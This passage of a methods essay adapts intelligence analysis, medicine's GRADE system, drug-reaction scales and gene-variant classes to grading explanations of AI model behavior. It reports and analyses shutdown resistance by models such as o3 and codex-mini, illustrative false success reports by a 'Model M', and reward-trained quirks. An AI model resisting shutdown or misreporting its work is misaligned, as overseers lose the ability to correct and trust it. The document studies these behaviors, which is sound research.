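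The last step is to name results that would change the verdict. If o3 repeatedly resisted shutdown with no task pending, that would strongly favor survival or the rogue role. One reader of Palisade's results tested the finishing habit by rewriting the prompt as a scoring rule. The model earned points for completing the task, but once a shutdown notice arrived, it earned points only if the shutdown went ahead. Adding a line much like "you will never run again" to this prompt made no appreciable difference. That weakens the case for survival based on row 6, although the reader had tuned the prompt on two of the models.

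The conclusion about o3 also does not apply to codex-mini, which resisted in 47% of runs even when its instructions left little doubt about which one took priority. For codex-mini, a habit of finishing tasks would start to look like a better explanation than unclear priority.

### Which part of the dispute is about facts

In an online discussion of DeepMind's results, one of its researchers said they no longer saw the experiment as much evidence of general self-preservation. The researcher said a model might resist shutdown because it would stop the particular task the model has been given, or because training has left the model inclined to preserve itself in general. The results fit the first explanation, and the researcher saw no need to add the second.

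A critic replied that the first case was the one people had worried about all along. Staying switched on helps with almost any goal, so a model that concludes from each new task that it should avoid shutdown will keep doing so, even without a lasting wish to survive. The researcher answered that the difference still matters, because if a model takes its goals from the prompt, people can write limits into the prompt.

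Part of this is the familiar disagreement over what "self-preservation" means. The illustrative table gives it 3% under the narrow definition and 73% under the looser one, which also counts unclear priority and the finishing habit. An entry can avoid the problem by keeping the narrower explanations in its columns and giving the total under each definition.

The rest of the disagreement is empirical. The critic predicted that an instruction that stopped shutdown resistance would not stop other unwanted actions, such as reporting the user to the government. The researcher expected general limits written in plain language to work, and to work better as models improved. Researchers could test these predictions by giving models one general rule and measuring how well they follow it in many unrelated situations.

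One commenter guessed that the model would still resist if told that its real goal was to obey the user's intent. The researcher agreed, but thought this would be because the model could not work out the user's intent in such a strange situation. Since both expected the same result, the test would not show whose explanation was right.

### Several causes, or none of those listed

The evidence suggests that the calculation above is wrong to assume that exactly one explanation is true. DeepMind's models resisted when a task was pending and the priorities were unclear. Either clarifying the priorities or letting the models finish first ended the resistance. Both conditions seem to have been necessary in that setup, so it makes no sense to ask what share of the resistance each one caused.

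A dispute about how small networks learn group operations ended similarly. A group operation combines two elements into a third, as when one shuffle of five cards followed by another amounts to a third shuffle. In 2023 Chughtai, Chan and Nanda concluded that networks trained on this task represent each shuffle as a matrix and multiply the matrices. In 2024 Stander and colleagues studied the same kind of network and concluded that it sorts the shuffles into cosets, which are equal-sized blocks built from a smaller group inside the larger one. They presented this as a different algorithm.

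Wu, Jaburi and colleagues then found structure that both papers had missed and gave a fuller description that unified the two explanations. They tested it by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network. For shuffles of five objects, the proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained, while the earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee. A benchmark that had listed the first two explanations as mutually exclusive would have marked a method wrong for finding what they had in common.

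An entry needs an option for several causes, with a note of which causes are involved and how they combine. The causes might all be necessary, or they might act in different runs. The explanations might also describe the same mechanism in different terms. Five causes can form 31 combinations, counting each cause alone, so the entry should list only those that lead to different predictions.

The list also needs a "none of these" entry. Heuer cites research showing that people are poor at thinking of all the possibilities, and Bayes' theorem cannot reveal what they missed, because it divides 100% among the listed explanations. Low likelihoods are a partial warning. Unclear priority is the most probable explanation in the table, at 51%, but if it were true, there would be only a 0.2 chance of finding that wording about survival matters, so the list may be missing an explanation.

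The share for "none of these" has to be a judgment, because nobody can calculate a likelihood for an unstated explanation. Reserving 10%, for example, would reduce the probability of "unclear priority" from 51% to 46%. The resulting list can serve as a soft label, which gives a probability for each candidate explanation instead of a single answer.

### Trials of Heuer's method

American and British intelligence agencies have taught analysis of competing hypotheses for years, but trials have found little sign that it makes people more accurate. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned 50 British analysts to use the method or to work as they liked. The analysts had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, using 12 clues and the size of each tribe. The correct answer was the most probable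 tribe, at 46%. Of the analysts who used the method, 36% chose that tribe, compared with 33% of those who did not.

The method did change how people worked. The differences suggest which parts are useful.

| What analysts did | With the method | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Took account of how diagnostic the clues were | 80% | 32% |
| Checked how sensitive their conclusion was | 60% | 4% |
| Used the sizes of the tribes | 12% | 52% |
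| Reached a conclusion that matched their own earlier judgments | 64% | 100% of the 16 who could be assessed |

Analysts using the method also rated the usefulness of individual clues much more accurately. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with an objective measure, compared with 0.17 for the others. Their answers were still no better, perhaps because Heuer's steps don't cover base rates such as the tribes' sizes. Many also departed from the instructions, and only 20% relied solely on inconsistent evidence.

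Heuer's main aim was to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004; published in a journal by Lehner and colleagues, 2008) studied this bias in 24 employees of a research company. They read 60 items of evidence about three possible causes of the 1989 explosion on the battleship USS Iowa. They rarely mistook evidence against an explanation for evidence in its favor, but they gave more weight to evidence that supported their current view.

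Among people with no experience of intelligence analysis, confidence in an explanation correlated with later ratings of evidence for it at 0.19 with the method and 0.77 without it. The method made no significant difference for people with experience. Each group had only five to seven people, so these comparisons are weak evidence either way.

Later trials were less encouraging. In 2016 Martha Whitesmith tested the version of the method taught to British analysts, using a disguised form of the intelligence about Iraq's biological and nuclear weapons. It did not significantly reduce confirmation bias or the influence of the order in which evidence arrived. Maegherman and colleagues asked 191 law students to investigate a suspect, and those trained in the method judged the suspect's guilt much as the others did. Both groups mostly asked questions that could clear the suspect, which left little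 bias to remove. Only about a third of the trained students said they had used the matrix.

The tribe task gave analysts exact and reliable numbers, which real investigators seldom have. Karvetski and Mandel therefore gave 227 Canadian graduates six cases with vague probabilities and informants of varying reliability, and asked them to judge whether a graffiti suspect was a gang member or a street artist. Participants who used the method were no more coherent than those who didn't, and slightly less consistent between cases with the same structure, though that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also gave weight to worthless evidence. An informant whose claim was as likely to be false as true influenced them about 32% as much as a perfectly reliable one.

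The layout of Heuer's matrix may also be a poor choice. In a later experiment, 161 university staff and students saw the same evidence either as text or in one of two matrices. Those who saw explanations in rows and evidence in columns were less likely to rely only on supporting evidence, while Heuer's layout showed no such benefit. In a companion study of 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets, 66% weighed evidence for and against without training in the method, and 19% relied only on supporting evidence.

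None of these trials involved explanations of AI behavior. In the tribe, battleship and graffiti tasks, the researchers supplied the possible answers, so those trials cannot show whether Heuer's first step helps people think of explanations they would otherwise miss. That step is still worth keeping, because the method cannot identify a cause that is missing from the entry.

The matrix is worth keeping as a record because other people can find the exact cell they disagree with, and the sensitivity check is valuable because few analysts do it unprompted. Raters should stop counting inconsistencies. They can instead estimate how likely each result would be under each explanation, treat related results as one item, and state their starting probabilities. Their final probabilities should add up to 100%. In the tribe experiment, the analysts' totals averaged 154% without the method and 177% with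 it, and adjusting each person's figures to sum to 100% cut the average error by 35%.

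## Grading the body of evidence with medicine's GRADE system

Calculating a likelihood ratio from a study's result assumes the result is sound, so someone also has to judge how far to trust the study. Medicine has a system for this called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). An informal group dissatisfied with the existing grading schemes began developing it in 2000, and more than 120 organizations from over 20 countries now use or endorse it.

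### What a grade means

Reviewers who use GRADE gather all the studies on a question and grade them together, one outcome at a time. The grade is high, moderate, low or very low. It expresses how certain the reviewers are that the true effect "lies on one side of a particular threshold, or in a particular range" (GRADE Working Group, *What is GRADE?*).

The choice of threshold can change the grade. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of corticosteroids for pneumonia. Pooled trials suggest that the drugs prevent 29 deaths per 1,000 patients, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 52. If reviewers want to know whether the drugs save any lives, this interval gives them no reason to lower the grade. If they want to know whether the drugs prevent at least 10 deaths per 1,000, they lower the grade by one level, because the true figure could plausibly be less than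 10.

Each grade comes with standard wording. Reviewers write that a treatment "improves" an outcome when certainty is high, "likely improves" it when certainty is moderate, and "may improve" it when certainty is low. When certainty is very low, they write that they are very uncertain. A benchmark entry could use the same words for any claim with a threshold, such as that deleting the user's remark about good news lowers Model M's rate of false reports by at least 5 points.

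Evidence from randomized trials starts with a rating of high, because random assignment makes the groups similar on average in everything except the treatment. Observational studies compare people who happened to receive different treatments. Their evidence starts at low, because the groups may also differ in ways that nobody measured.

Reviewers can then lower the grade for five reasons: risk of bias, indirectness, inconsistency, imprecision and publication bias. They can raise the grade of observational evidence if the effect is large or grows with the dose. A relative risk above 2 can justify raising it one level, and one above 5 can justify two, since unmeasured differences between groups rarely produce effects of that size. For example, babies who slept on their fronts had 4.46 times the odds of sudden infant death, enough to raise the grade by one level. The full GRADE system also allows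 a higher grade when any remaining bias would probably have hidden the effect instead of creating it.

### What changed in 2025

By 2025 GRADE's guidance had spread across many articles, some of them highly specialized. *Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt, Agoritsas and colleagues, 2025) opened a seven-part BMJ series that reduces the guidance to the essential judgments. The four grades, the starting levels and the five reasons for lowering a grade stayed the same.

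The series simplified how reviewers reach those judgments. They now choose between two thresholds, any effect or an important effect, and no longer need separate boundaries for moderate and large effects, which had proved hard to use. They also classify each study as having a low or high risk of bias. If the high-risk studies carry most of the statistical weight, with suggested cutoffs of 55% or 65%, reviewers normally lower the grade. Otherwise they don't lower it, but they compare the results of the two groups and use only the low-risk studies if the results differ substantially, or all the studies if they are similar.

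A group of GRADE methodologists developed Core GRADE, which the GRADE Working Group has not formally endorsed. The working group made a smaller simplification of its own, keeping the definition based on thresholds but dropping a set of labels for how much context goes into choosing a threshold, because the labels had confused users (Hultcrantz, Schünemann and colleagues, 2025, *GRADE Certainty Ratings*).

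### The dispute over starting levels

Critics object to starting every observational study at the same level. Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012), in *From the Trenches*, pointed out that this rule treats a careful study that follows patients over time and adjusts for their differences the same as a simple before-and-after comparison. *Systems for rating bodies of evidence used in systematic reviews*, a survey of reviews about air pollution, notes that some observational designs may handle particular kinds of confounding much better than an experiment would. *Current experience with applying the GRADE approach to public health interventions* reports that several groups using GRADE in public health found it hard to weigh one or a few randomized trials against a larger number of non-randomized studies.

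In *Core GRADE 4*, Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025) defend the low starting grade by arguing that differences between groups can remain after any statistical adjustment. Reviewers can start low and raise the grade later, or they can use ROBINS-I, a detailed questionnaire that assesses confounding in each study. According to the training slides in Cochrane's *Assessing the certainty of evidence* (2021), the usual starting level does not apply to reviewers who use ROBINS-I. Guyatt and colleagues expect both routes to lead to the same grade, but cite studies showing that review teams often use ROBINS-I incorrectly.

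Another solution is to set the starting grade by counting features of the study design. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of adverse health effects associated with mycotoxin exposure* checks whether researchers controlled the exposure, whether the exposure came before the outcome, whether the study had data on individuals, and whether it had a comparison group. Evidence starts at high if it has all four features, moderate if it has three, low if it has two, and very low if it has one or none.

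This approach suits research on models, where many designs are neither trials nor observational studies in the usual sense. For explanations of behavior, though, the most important feature of a study is whether researchers changed the cause the claim names.

### Where evidence about models should start

The GRADE Working Group discourages modified versions of its system, so anyone who adapts GRADE for a benchmark should publish their own criteria and call the result an "evidence grade". The starting levels below are an untested proposal.

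| Evidence | Starting level |
|---|---|
| Retraining the model without the suspected data or reward | High for claims about training |
| Changing the prompt or the activations | High for claims about the prompt or the internal mechanism; low for claims about training |
| Correlations in training data, or differences between released versions | Low |
| The model's own account of its behavior | Very low |

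Retraining is the nearest equivalent of a randomized trial. It is better in one respect, because researchers can train two copies of a model that differ only in the suspected cause, while no two patients are identical. But removing data has side effects. Deleting every document that mentions goblins, for example, also removes a lot of fantasy fiction and shrinks the training set. Researchers can reduce this problem by replacing the deleted documents with similar ones that lack the suspected feature, much as a trial gives the control group a placebo.

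Changing a prompt is also an experiment, and it takes much less compute. It shows what the finished model responds to, but gives only indirect evidence of how training made it respond that way. The same is true of changing the model's activations.

Correlations start at low certainty for the same reason observational studies do in medicine. Behaviors that almost never occur without the suspected cause are an exception. Guyatt and colleagues describe a study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy, of whom 1.64 per 1,000 were admitted to hospital with bleeding within 30 days. The study had no control group, but it gives high-certainty evidence of harm because such bleeding is so rare in people who have not had the procedure. Similarly, if a model recites a password that appears in only one training document, we can conclude without a control group that the password came from that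 document.

A model's own account of its behavior resembles a case series, a report on treated patients with no untreated group. Such reports start at low in GRADE, but reviewers almost always lower them to very low because they lack a comparison. A model's account also lacks a comparison, and the model may be wrong about itself, as Anthropic found when it withdrew an interpretation based on Mythos 5's written reasoning. These accounts are still useful for suggesting candidate explanations, such as the puzzle explanation for shutdown resistance, which came from one.

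### Reasons to lower or raise the grade

| Reason to lower | Example in medicine | Equivalent for a model behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Doctors know which patients received the drug | Researchers choose the prompts after seeing the results |
| Indirectness | A trial measures pain, but the question is about mobility | Researchers test another version of the model, or an open-weight stand-in |
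| Inconsistency | Trials give conflicting results that nobody can explain | The effect appears with some random seeds or prompt wordings but not others |
| Imprecision | The confidence interval crosses the threshold | The interval crosses the threshold, often because there were few training runs |
| Publication bias | Unfavorable trials go unpublished | Retraining experiments that didn't remove the behavior go unreported |

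Each flaw should count only once. A small study of a stand-in model, for example, loses one level for imprecision and another for indirectness, but the study's small size should not also count as a risk of bias.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) gives an invented example of a risk of bias that is easy to miss. Researchers claim to have found the parts of a medical model that detect heart attacks. Patching these parts raises the probability that the model assigns to the label "urgent". An auditor reproduces the result, then measures how much the model prefers "urgent" to "not urgent". On this measure, several of the parts have no effect or the opposite effect. The experiment was otherwise well run, but its choice of measure invalidated the conclusion.

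Outsiders often can't avoid indirectness, because they can retrain an open-weight model but not GPT-5.5. A reasonable rule would lower the grade by one level if the open-weight stand-in shows the same behavior and had similar training, and by two if the training was different. Even small differences in training can matter, as they did in the replication of the auditing game.

Inconsistency is common in research on model internals. Lan and colleagues cite work showing that sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's activity into recognizable features, can find different features when trained with different random seeds. Other work shows that the circuit behind a behavior can change with the format of the prompt. If researchers can explain an inconsistency, they should narrow the claim instead of lowering the grade. For example, if an effect appears only in long conversations, a claim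 limited to long conversations can still be well supported.

Imprecision is easy to underestimate, because researchers can sample thousands of responses from one model. For a claim about training, the relevant sample size is the number of training runs. Suppose researchers train three pairs of copies of Model M. In each pair, one copy's graders see only the final message, and the other's also see the test log. The second copy makes fewer false reports in every pair, by 25, 15 and 5 percentage points. (These numbers are illustrative.) The average reduction is 15 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 40-point reduction to a 10-point increase:

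15 ± 4.30 × 10/√3 ≈ 15 ± 25,

where 10 is the standard deviation of the three differences and 4.30 is the multiplier for a sample of three. The interval includes both an important reduction and an important increase, and under Core GRADE that usually costs two levels. More responses from the same six copies would barely narrow it.

The reasons for raising a grade need more care. Medicine's cutoffs of 2 and 5 come from modeling how much confounding is likely in studies of patients, and there is no reason to think they apply to training data. A dose-response pattern can also mislead. Several studies found that people who drank more coffee had more pancreatic cancer, but the cause was smoking, since heavier smokers drank more coffee. The same problem arises when a phrase becomes more common as training continues, because many other things change during training.

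### When the developer explains its own product

GRADE has no separate category for evidence that only one party can see, but it has long dealt with drug companies that test their own drugs. Guyatt and colleagues describe 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency judged 38 positive, and 37 of those were published. It judged the other 36 negative or questionable; 22 of these remained unpublished, and 11 appeared in journals as positive. Core GRADE users should therefore consider lowering the grade when all the available studies are small and industry sponsored most or all of them.

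Researchers could measure the problem in that case because they had the agency's list of trials. Readers of a developer's explanation of its own model have no such list, so they cannot tell how many analyses the developer tried before it found one that worked. But the developer may be the only party that can inspect the rewards, search the training data and retrain the model, so a rule that discounted all developer evidence would discard the most informative experiments.

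A benchmark can lower the grade for selective reporting when the developer chose the analysis after seeing the data and outsiders cannot check it. It can restore the grade if the developer registers the test in advance or lets an outside team repeat it. Guyatt and colleagues advise against lowering a grade when the bias would have worked against the finding. By the same reasoning, a developer's admission that its own training caused a problem is more credible than a claim that users caused it.

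### Grading OpenAI's explanation of the goblins

The goblin habit mentioned at the start is a real case. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces it to "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. OpenAI first noticed the pattern after launching GPT-5.1, when use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI says that training for the Nerdy personality rewarded metaphors about creatures and that the habit then spread to other conversations.

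This explanation contains several claims, and the evidence for them differs. The grades below are judgments under the proposed criteria.

| Claim | Evidence reported | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing Nerdy increases goblin mentions | Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT responses and 66.7% of "goblin" mentions; mentions fell after OpenAI retired it | Moderate |
| The Nerdy reward taught the model the habit | In 76.2% of the datasets audited, the reward gave higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" | Low |
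| The habit spread from Nerdy training to other conversations | Mentions grew by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt | Low |
| Training on the model's own outputs made it worse | GPT-5.5's training data included many examples with creature words | Very low |

**The Nerdy setting.** The two percentages imply that a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many goblin mentions as any other response:

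(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78.

This evidence is observational because users chose the personality themselves, and people who choose "Nerdy" may ask about fantasy games more often. But such topics would have to be at least 78 times as common among Nerdy users to explain the whole difference. That is hard to believe, so the grade can rise from low, though raising it two levels would be too generous without the underlying counts. OpenAI sampled the model with and without the Nerdy prompt during training, but it used these samples to study how the habit grew, not to measure the effect of the prompt.

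OpenAI compared how rewards scored answers to the same task with and without the creature words. The comparison is good evidence that one reward in particular favored answers with the words. It doesn't show that the reward favored the words themselves, because an answer with a goblin in it may also be more playful in general. OpenAI could easily check this by replacing "goblin" with an ordinary noun in the same answers and scoring them again. Even if the scores fell, that would not show that the model would have lacked the habit without the reward. OpenAI also doesn't report how large a scoring advantage the answers with creature words had.

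OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, so the growth of creature metaphors elsewhere suggests that the habit transferred. But the metaphors would also increase both with and without the prompt if some other part of training encouraged them everywhere, just as smoking explained the link between coffee drinking and cancer. OpenAI's audit of the reward signals is evidence against this alternative but doesn't rule it out. GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. So the Nerdy prompt isn't necessary for the habit, but the increase fits either explanation.

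OpenAI suggests a feedback loop in which its models produced text mentioning goblins, some of that text became training data, and later models learned the habit from it. The search of GPT-5.5's training data shows that it contained such material. But nobody can tell whether the material had any effect without comparing the data to earlier data, or the model to one trained without those examples.

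The account reports no retraining test. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. It says this makes goblins less likely to appear where they don't belong, but it gives no mention rate for a model trained that way. GPT-5.5 can't serve as the test because its training began before OpenAI found the cause. Since OpenAI made both changes, a later model with fewer goblins would not show which one worked. The decisive experiment would train four versions, perhaps at a small scale: one with both the reward and the unfiltered data, one with neither, one with only the reward, and one with only the unfiltered data. Each version would need several seeds.

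OpenAI told GPT-5.5 to avoid goblins in Codex, its coding tool, and published a command that removes the instruction. Outsiders can run one small test by comparing the model's output with and without the instruction. This would measure the instruction's effect but wouldn't show where the habit of mentioning goblins came from.

OpenAI's explanation may be right despite the low grades. It is plausible and, as an admission about the company's own training, not especially self-serving. A reader could reasonably give it a high probability by drawing on general knowledge of how rewards shape models, whereas the evidence grade covers only the studies of this case. More generally, developers may be more willing to publish the causes of funny, harmless habits than of embarrassing ones. If so, a benchmark that relied on such accounts would contain too many easy cases.

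### How well GRADE itself works

The case for GRADE depends partly on whether different people give the same evidence the same grade. Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013), in *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence*, asked 10 students and 15 members of the GRADE Working Group to rate the evidence for 16 outcomes, first by general impression and then with GRADE. On a scale where 1 is perfect reliability, the reliability of two raters rose from 0.31 by impression to 0.66 with GRADE among students, and from 0.27 to 0.72 among members. With four raters using GRADE, it was 0.84 among students and 0.79 among members. Asking pairs to agree on a joint rating did not improve reliability.

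These figures are encouraging but probably too favorable to GRADE. All the raters had just completed two training exercises, and since they always used GRADE second, some of the improvement may come from looking at the evidence twice.

Hartling and colleagues found weaker agreement when pairs of experienced reviewers graded three of their own systematic reviews. Kappa, their measure of agreement, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For the overall grade, kappa was 0.44 in one review and 0.18 in another. They could not calculate it for the third, where the reviewers agreed 58% of the time. Agreement on precision was consistently poor, with kappas of about 0.2, partly because the reviewers had no accepted threshold for an important effect. Hartling and colleagues concluded that they needed to set one in advance. A benchmark should require this too and collect at least two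 separate ratings before any discussion.

BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* acknowledges that two people using GRADE might reasonably reach different conclusions from the same evidence. GRADE still lets them see which judgment they disagree about.

*Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades* (Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans, 2015) tested whether GRADE grades predict how stable estimates remain as new studies appear. It covered 160 bodies of evidence, graded with the version of GRADE used by US evidence centers. Experts had expected at least 86% of high-graded estimates to remain stable, but 71% to 76% did, depending on the definition of stability. They had expected at most 33% of estimates with the lowest grade to remain stable, but 54% did under the strictest definition. Only the moderate grade matched expectations under every definition.

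The grades therefore did little to separate findings that would last from those that wouldn't. They scored between 0.56 and 0.58 on the C index, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Gartlehner and colleagues suggest that many of the low grades were too strict. Stability is an imperfect test, though, because an estimate can also stay the same when every new study repeats the same mistake, and a low grade is meant as a warning of this.

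Because of these results, a benchmark should not translate "high" into 95% or any other fixed probability without checking that the number is accurate. Medicine rarely has known answers to check its grades against, but researchers who plant a behavior in a model know its cause. They could give raters the kind of evidence available for natural behaviors, hide the planted cause, and count how often explanations with each grade are right.

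### A proposal to audit interpretability claims

Lan and colleagues want something similar for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how models work internally, and they cite GRADE as a precedent. They begin with the dispute over group operations, where both of the conflicting papers had passed peer review. They argue that the field needs review that continues after publication, on a shared platform where researchers post replications, failed experiments and criticism. Experts would turn the lessons into guidelines. Software would record which assumptions and results each claim depends on, and automatically lower the claim's credibility if one of them failed.

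Letter grades appear in one worked example, which assesses whether a proposed circuit is minimal, meaning that removing any part would harm its performance. A program combines the experimental results into a score between 0 and 1, and cutoffs from 0.95 down to 0.60 determine the grade, from A to E. These grades are narrower than GRADE's, because a circuit could earn an A for minimality even if the experiments covered only one prompt format.

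Lan and colleagues also built a simple tool in which a language model checks a written explanation against ten guidelines. In a toy example, the explanation passed eight and failed two, because it did not report results for multiple seeds or consider equally good ways to trim the circuit. The tool checks whether the text provides evidence for each point, not whether that evidence is sound, so authors could improve their score by writing more carefully. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigor.

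They also respond to the objection that standards are premature in such a young field and could discourage new methods. They want to start with drafts that anyone can revise, and they argue that waiting would let research pile up and become even harder to organize. They answer the related worry that techniques change too quickly by saying that general approaches such as activation patching are likely to last.

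The reply is more convincing for reporting standards than for grades. Researchers can list their seeds, prompts and failed experiments today, and this information will remain useful whatever standards the field adopts later. Letter grades are riskier, because readers may treat an A as a guarantee before anyone has measured how often A-graded claims hold up. GRADE's history supports both sides. Its developers were still removing confusing categories 25 years after they began, so early standards can improve with use. But medical guidelines had relied on GRADE for years before researchers found how weakly those grades predicted stable results.

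## Borrowing medicine's categories for single cases and conflicting verdicts

GRADE mostly rates general effects, such as whether a drug saves lives among people with pneumonia. A benchmark entry is often about a single case, such as why a particular version of a model behaved a certain way. Doctors face a similar question when a patient develops a rash after starting a new drug, as do geneticists when a test shows an unfamiliar change in a patient's gene. Both professions sort such cases into standard categories, and geneticists also publish the cases on which they disagree.

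### Did the drug cause this reaction?

The World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC), a Swedish body that studies reports of side effects, have a widely used system for judging suspected drug reactions. Raters assign each reaction to one of six categories: certain, probable, possible, unlikely, conditional or unassessable. Broadly, a "certain" reaction has no other plausible explanation, while a "possible" one could also come from the patient's illness or another drug. *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* (Mouton, Mehta and colleagues, 2017) describes "conditional" as a temporary label for cases awaiting more information. The official guidance is deliberately not explicit, so raters rely heavily on judgment.

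The last two categories would be useful in a benchmark. "Conditional" would suit a behavior whose retraining test is still under way, and "unassessable" would suit a behavior in a retired model that nobody can run.

This system is only for single reports. When several reports describe the same reaction, UMC's *Clinical assessment* recommends the Bradford Hill criteria, a 1965 checklist for judging whether an association is causal. The same distinction applies to models. The original PyPI attack was a single case, but the 80% rate of severely harmful actions in Anthropic's simulation comes from a series of cases.

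Naranjo and colleagues took a more structured approach in 1981 with a ten-item questionnaire. The table shows the points for five of the items, taken from the *Naranjo Adverse Drug Reaction Probability Scale*, with possible equivalents for models.

| Question about the drug | Yes | No | Equivalent for a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the reaction begin after the patient took it? | +2 | −1 | Did the behavior begin after the suspected prompt element or training source came in? |
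| Did the patient improve after stopping it? | +1 | 0 | Does removing the element or source reduce the behavior? |
| Did the reaction return when the patient took it again? | +2 | −1 | Does restoring it bring the behavior back? |
| Could something else have caused the reaction on its own? | −1 | +2 | Could another candidate explanation account for the behavior? |
| Did the reaction return with a placebo? | −1 | +1 | Does an irrelevant remark of the same length have the same effect? |

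The other five questions are worth at most one point each, and "don't know" always scores zero. A total of 9 or more means the drug definitely caused the reaction, 5 to 8 means it probably did, 1 to 4 means it possibly did, and 0 or less means the link is doubtful.

A benchmark shouldn't copy these points unchanged. A drug can be rated a "probable" cause even if nobody tested what happens when the patient stops taking it. It gets two points for timing, two for having no alternative cause, and one for earlier reports of the same reaction. With a model, "no alternative cause" may only mean that nobody has looked for one.

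### Removing and restoring the suspected cause

Doctors call stopping the suspected drug "dechallenge" and giving it again "rechallenge". If a rash clears up after dechallenge, that is fairly weak evidence that the drug caused it, because many rashes clear up by themselves. If the rash returns after rechallenge, coincidence becomes much less likely. But doctors often can't give the drug again, since a second reaction might be worse.

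Researchers can safely restore text they have deleted from a prompt. In the Model M example, which uses illustrative numbers, deleting the user's remark about good news cut false reports of success from 31% to 12%. Putting it back should return the rate to about 31%. Restoration adds less here than in medicine, because a model starts each conversation afresh, with no illness to recover from, and researchers can run both prompts side by side in random order. It is still worth doing when they test a commercial model over several weeks, because it can reveal that the developer changed the model during the test.

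OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality and did not restore it. Goblin mentions fell afterward, but something else could have changed at the same time. Giving the same model the Nerdy prompt again, and measuring the rate of goblin mentions with and without it, would complete the test.

A training source is harder to remove because its effects remain in the finished model, just as liver damage can outlast the drug that caused it. Researchers have to retrain the model without the source, but they can then restore it with little compute by training the new copy further on that source. If the behavior returns, the source can cause it, but this doesn't prove that it did so in the original model, where the same documents were mixed with the rest of the training data and may have had less influence.

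A failed removal test can also mislead. If two training sources can each produce the habit, removing only one may change nothing, so the researchers would need to remove both before ruling out either.

### How well raters agree about drug reactions

Naranjo's questionnaire at first seemed to improve agreement between raters greatly. Mouton and colleagues report that in the original study, kappa between pairs of raters was 0.21 to about 0.4 with unstructured judgment and 0.69 to 0.86 with the questionnaire. Later users agreed less. In *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment*, seven investigators applied Naranjo's questionnaire to 40 cases and reached an overall kappa of 0.45. Two other studies found that raters agreed about equally well with the questionnaire and with unstructured judgment.

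Mouton and colleagues compared the Liverpool tool, a flowchart adapted from Naranjo's questions, with the WHO-UMC categories. Four experienced raters assessed 48 suspected reactions. For each reaction, two raters chosen at random used the flowchart and the other two used the WHO-UMC categories.

| | WHO-UMC | Liverpool flowchart |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters chose the same category | 71% | 46% |
| Kappa (95% confidence interval) | 0.61 (0.43 to 0.80) | 0.27 (0.07 to 0.46) |

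The flowchart's added structure did not make the raters agree more. They were new to the flowchart but familiar with unstructured judgment, which may explain part of the gap. The flowchart also discarded information, since about half of the assessments never reached the question about giving the drug again.

Much of the disagreement came from judging how likely it was that the patient's illness had caused the event and whether objective evidence supported the suspected mechanism. Doctors and pharmacists tended to answer these two questions differently. Raters of model behavior will probably have similar trouble with alternative causes. A form that makes them name the alternative they have in mind would at least show whether they are considering the same one.

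### Five classes for gene variants

A gene variant is a difference in DNA that may cause disease or be harmless. Most laboratories classify variants with guidelines that the Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP) and the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) issued in 2015. They have five classes: pathogenic (disease-causing), likely pathogenic, uncertain significance, likely benign and benign. *Is 'likely pathogenic' really 90% likely?* (Harrison and Rehm, 2019) reports that the committee that wrote the guidelines defined "likely" as more than 90% certainty and admitted that the figure was arbitrary. The classes describe a variant in general, not its role in one patient's illness, so the nearest equivalent is a claim about one version of a model rather than about a single run.

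"Uncertain significance" covers variants with a 10% to 90% probability of being pathogenic. It includes both variants with almost no evidence and variants with conflicting evidence, which a benchmark should keep separate. Some laboratories divide the class into high, middle and low. When four of them examined about 151,000 variants, none from the low group had moved up to likely pathogenic or pathogenic, while 10% of the high group had changed class, either up or down. The division is useful for deciding what to study next, but the middle group still mixes variants that lack evidence with variants whose evidence conflicts.

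### The Bayesian version

Laboratories rate each item of evidence as supporting, moderate, strong or very strong, then follow rules for combining the ratings. In 2018, Tavtigian, Greenblatt and colleagues translated these rules into likelihood ratios in *Modeling the ACMG/AMP Variant Classification Guidelines as a Bayesian Classification Framework*. A supporting item multiplies the odds that a variant is pathogenic by 2.08, a moderate item by 4.3, a strong item by 18.7 and a very strong item by 350. Each value is the square of the one before it, so two items at one level count as much as one item at the next level.

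Suppose a variant starts with a 10% chance of being pathogenic and has two strong items in its favor:

prior odds = 0.10 / 0.90 ≈ 0.111

posterior odds ≈ 0.111 × 18.7 × 18.7 ≈ 38.9

posterior probability ≈ 38.9 / 39.9 ≈ 0.975

The guidelines classify this combination as pathogenic, but its probability is below the 99% that Tavtigian and colleagues require for that class. It was one of only two of the 18 rules that did not fit their model.

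Multiplying by 18.7 twice assumes that the two items are independent. If they are two papers about the same patients, the second should count for less, like the overlapping shutdown experiments:

| What the second item adds | Multiply by | Probability | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much as the first | 18.7 | 97.5% | Likely pathogenic |
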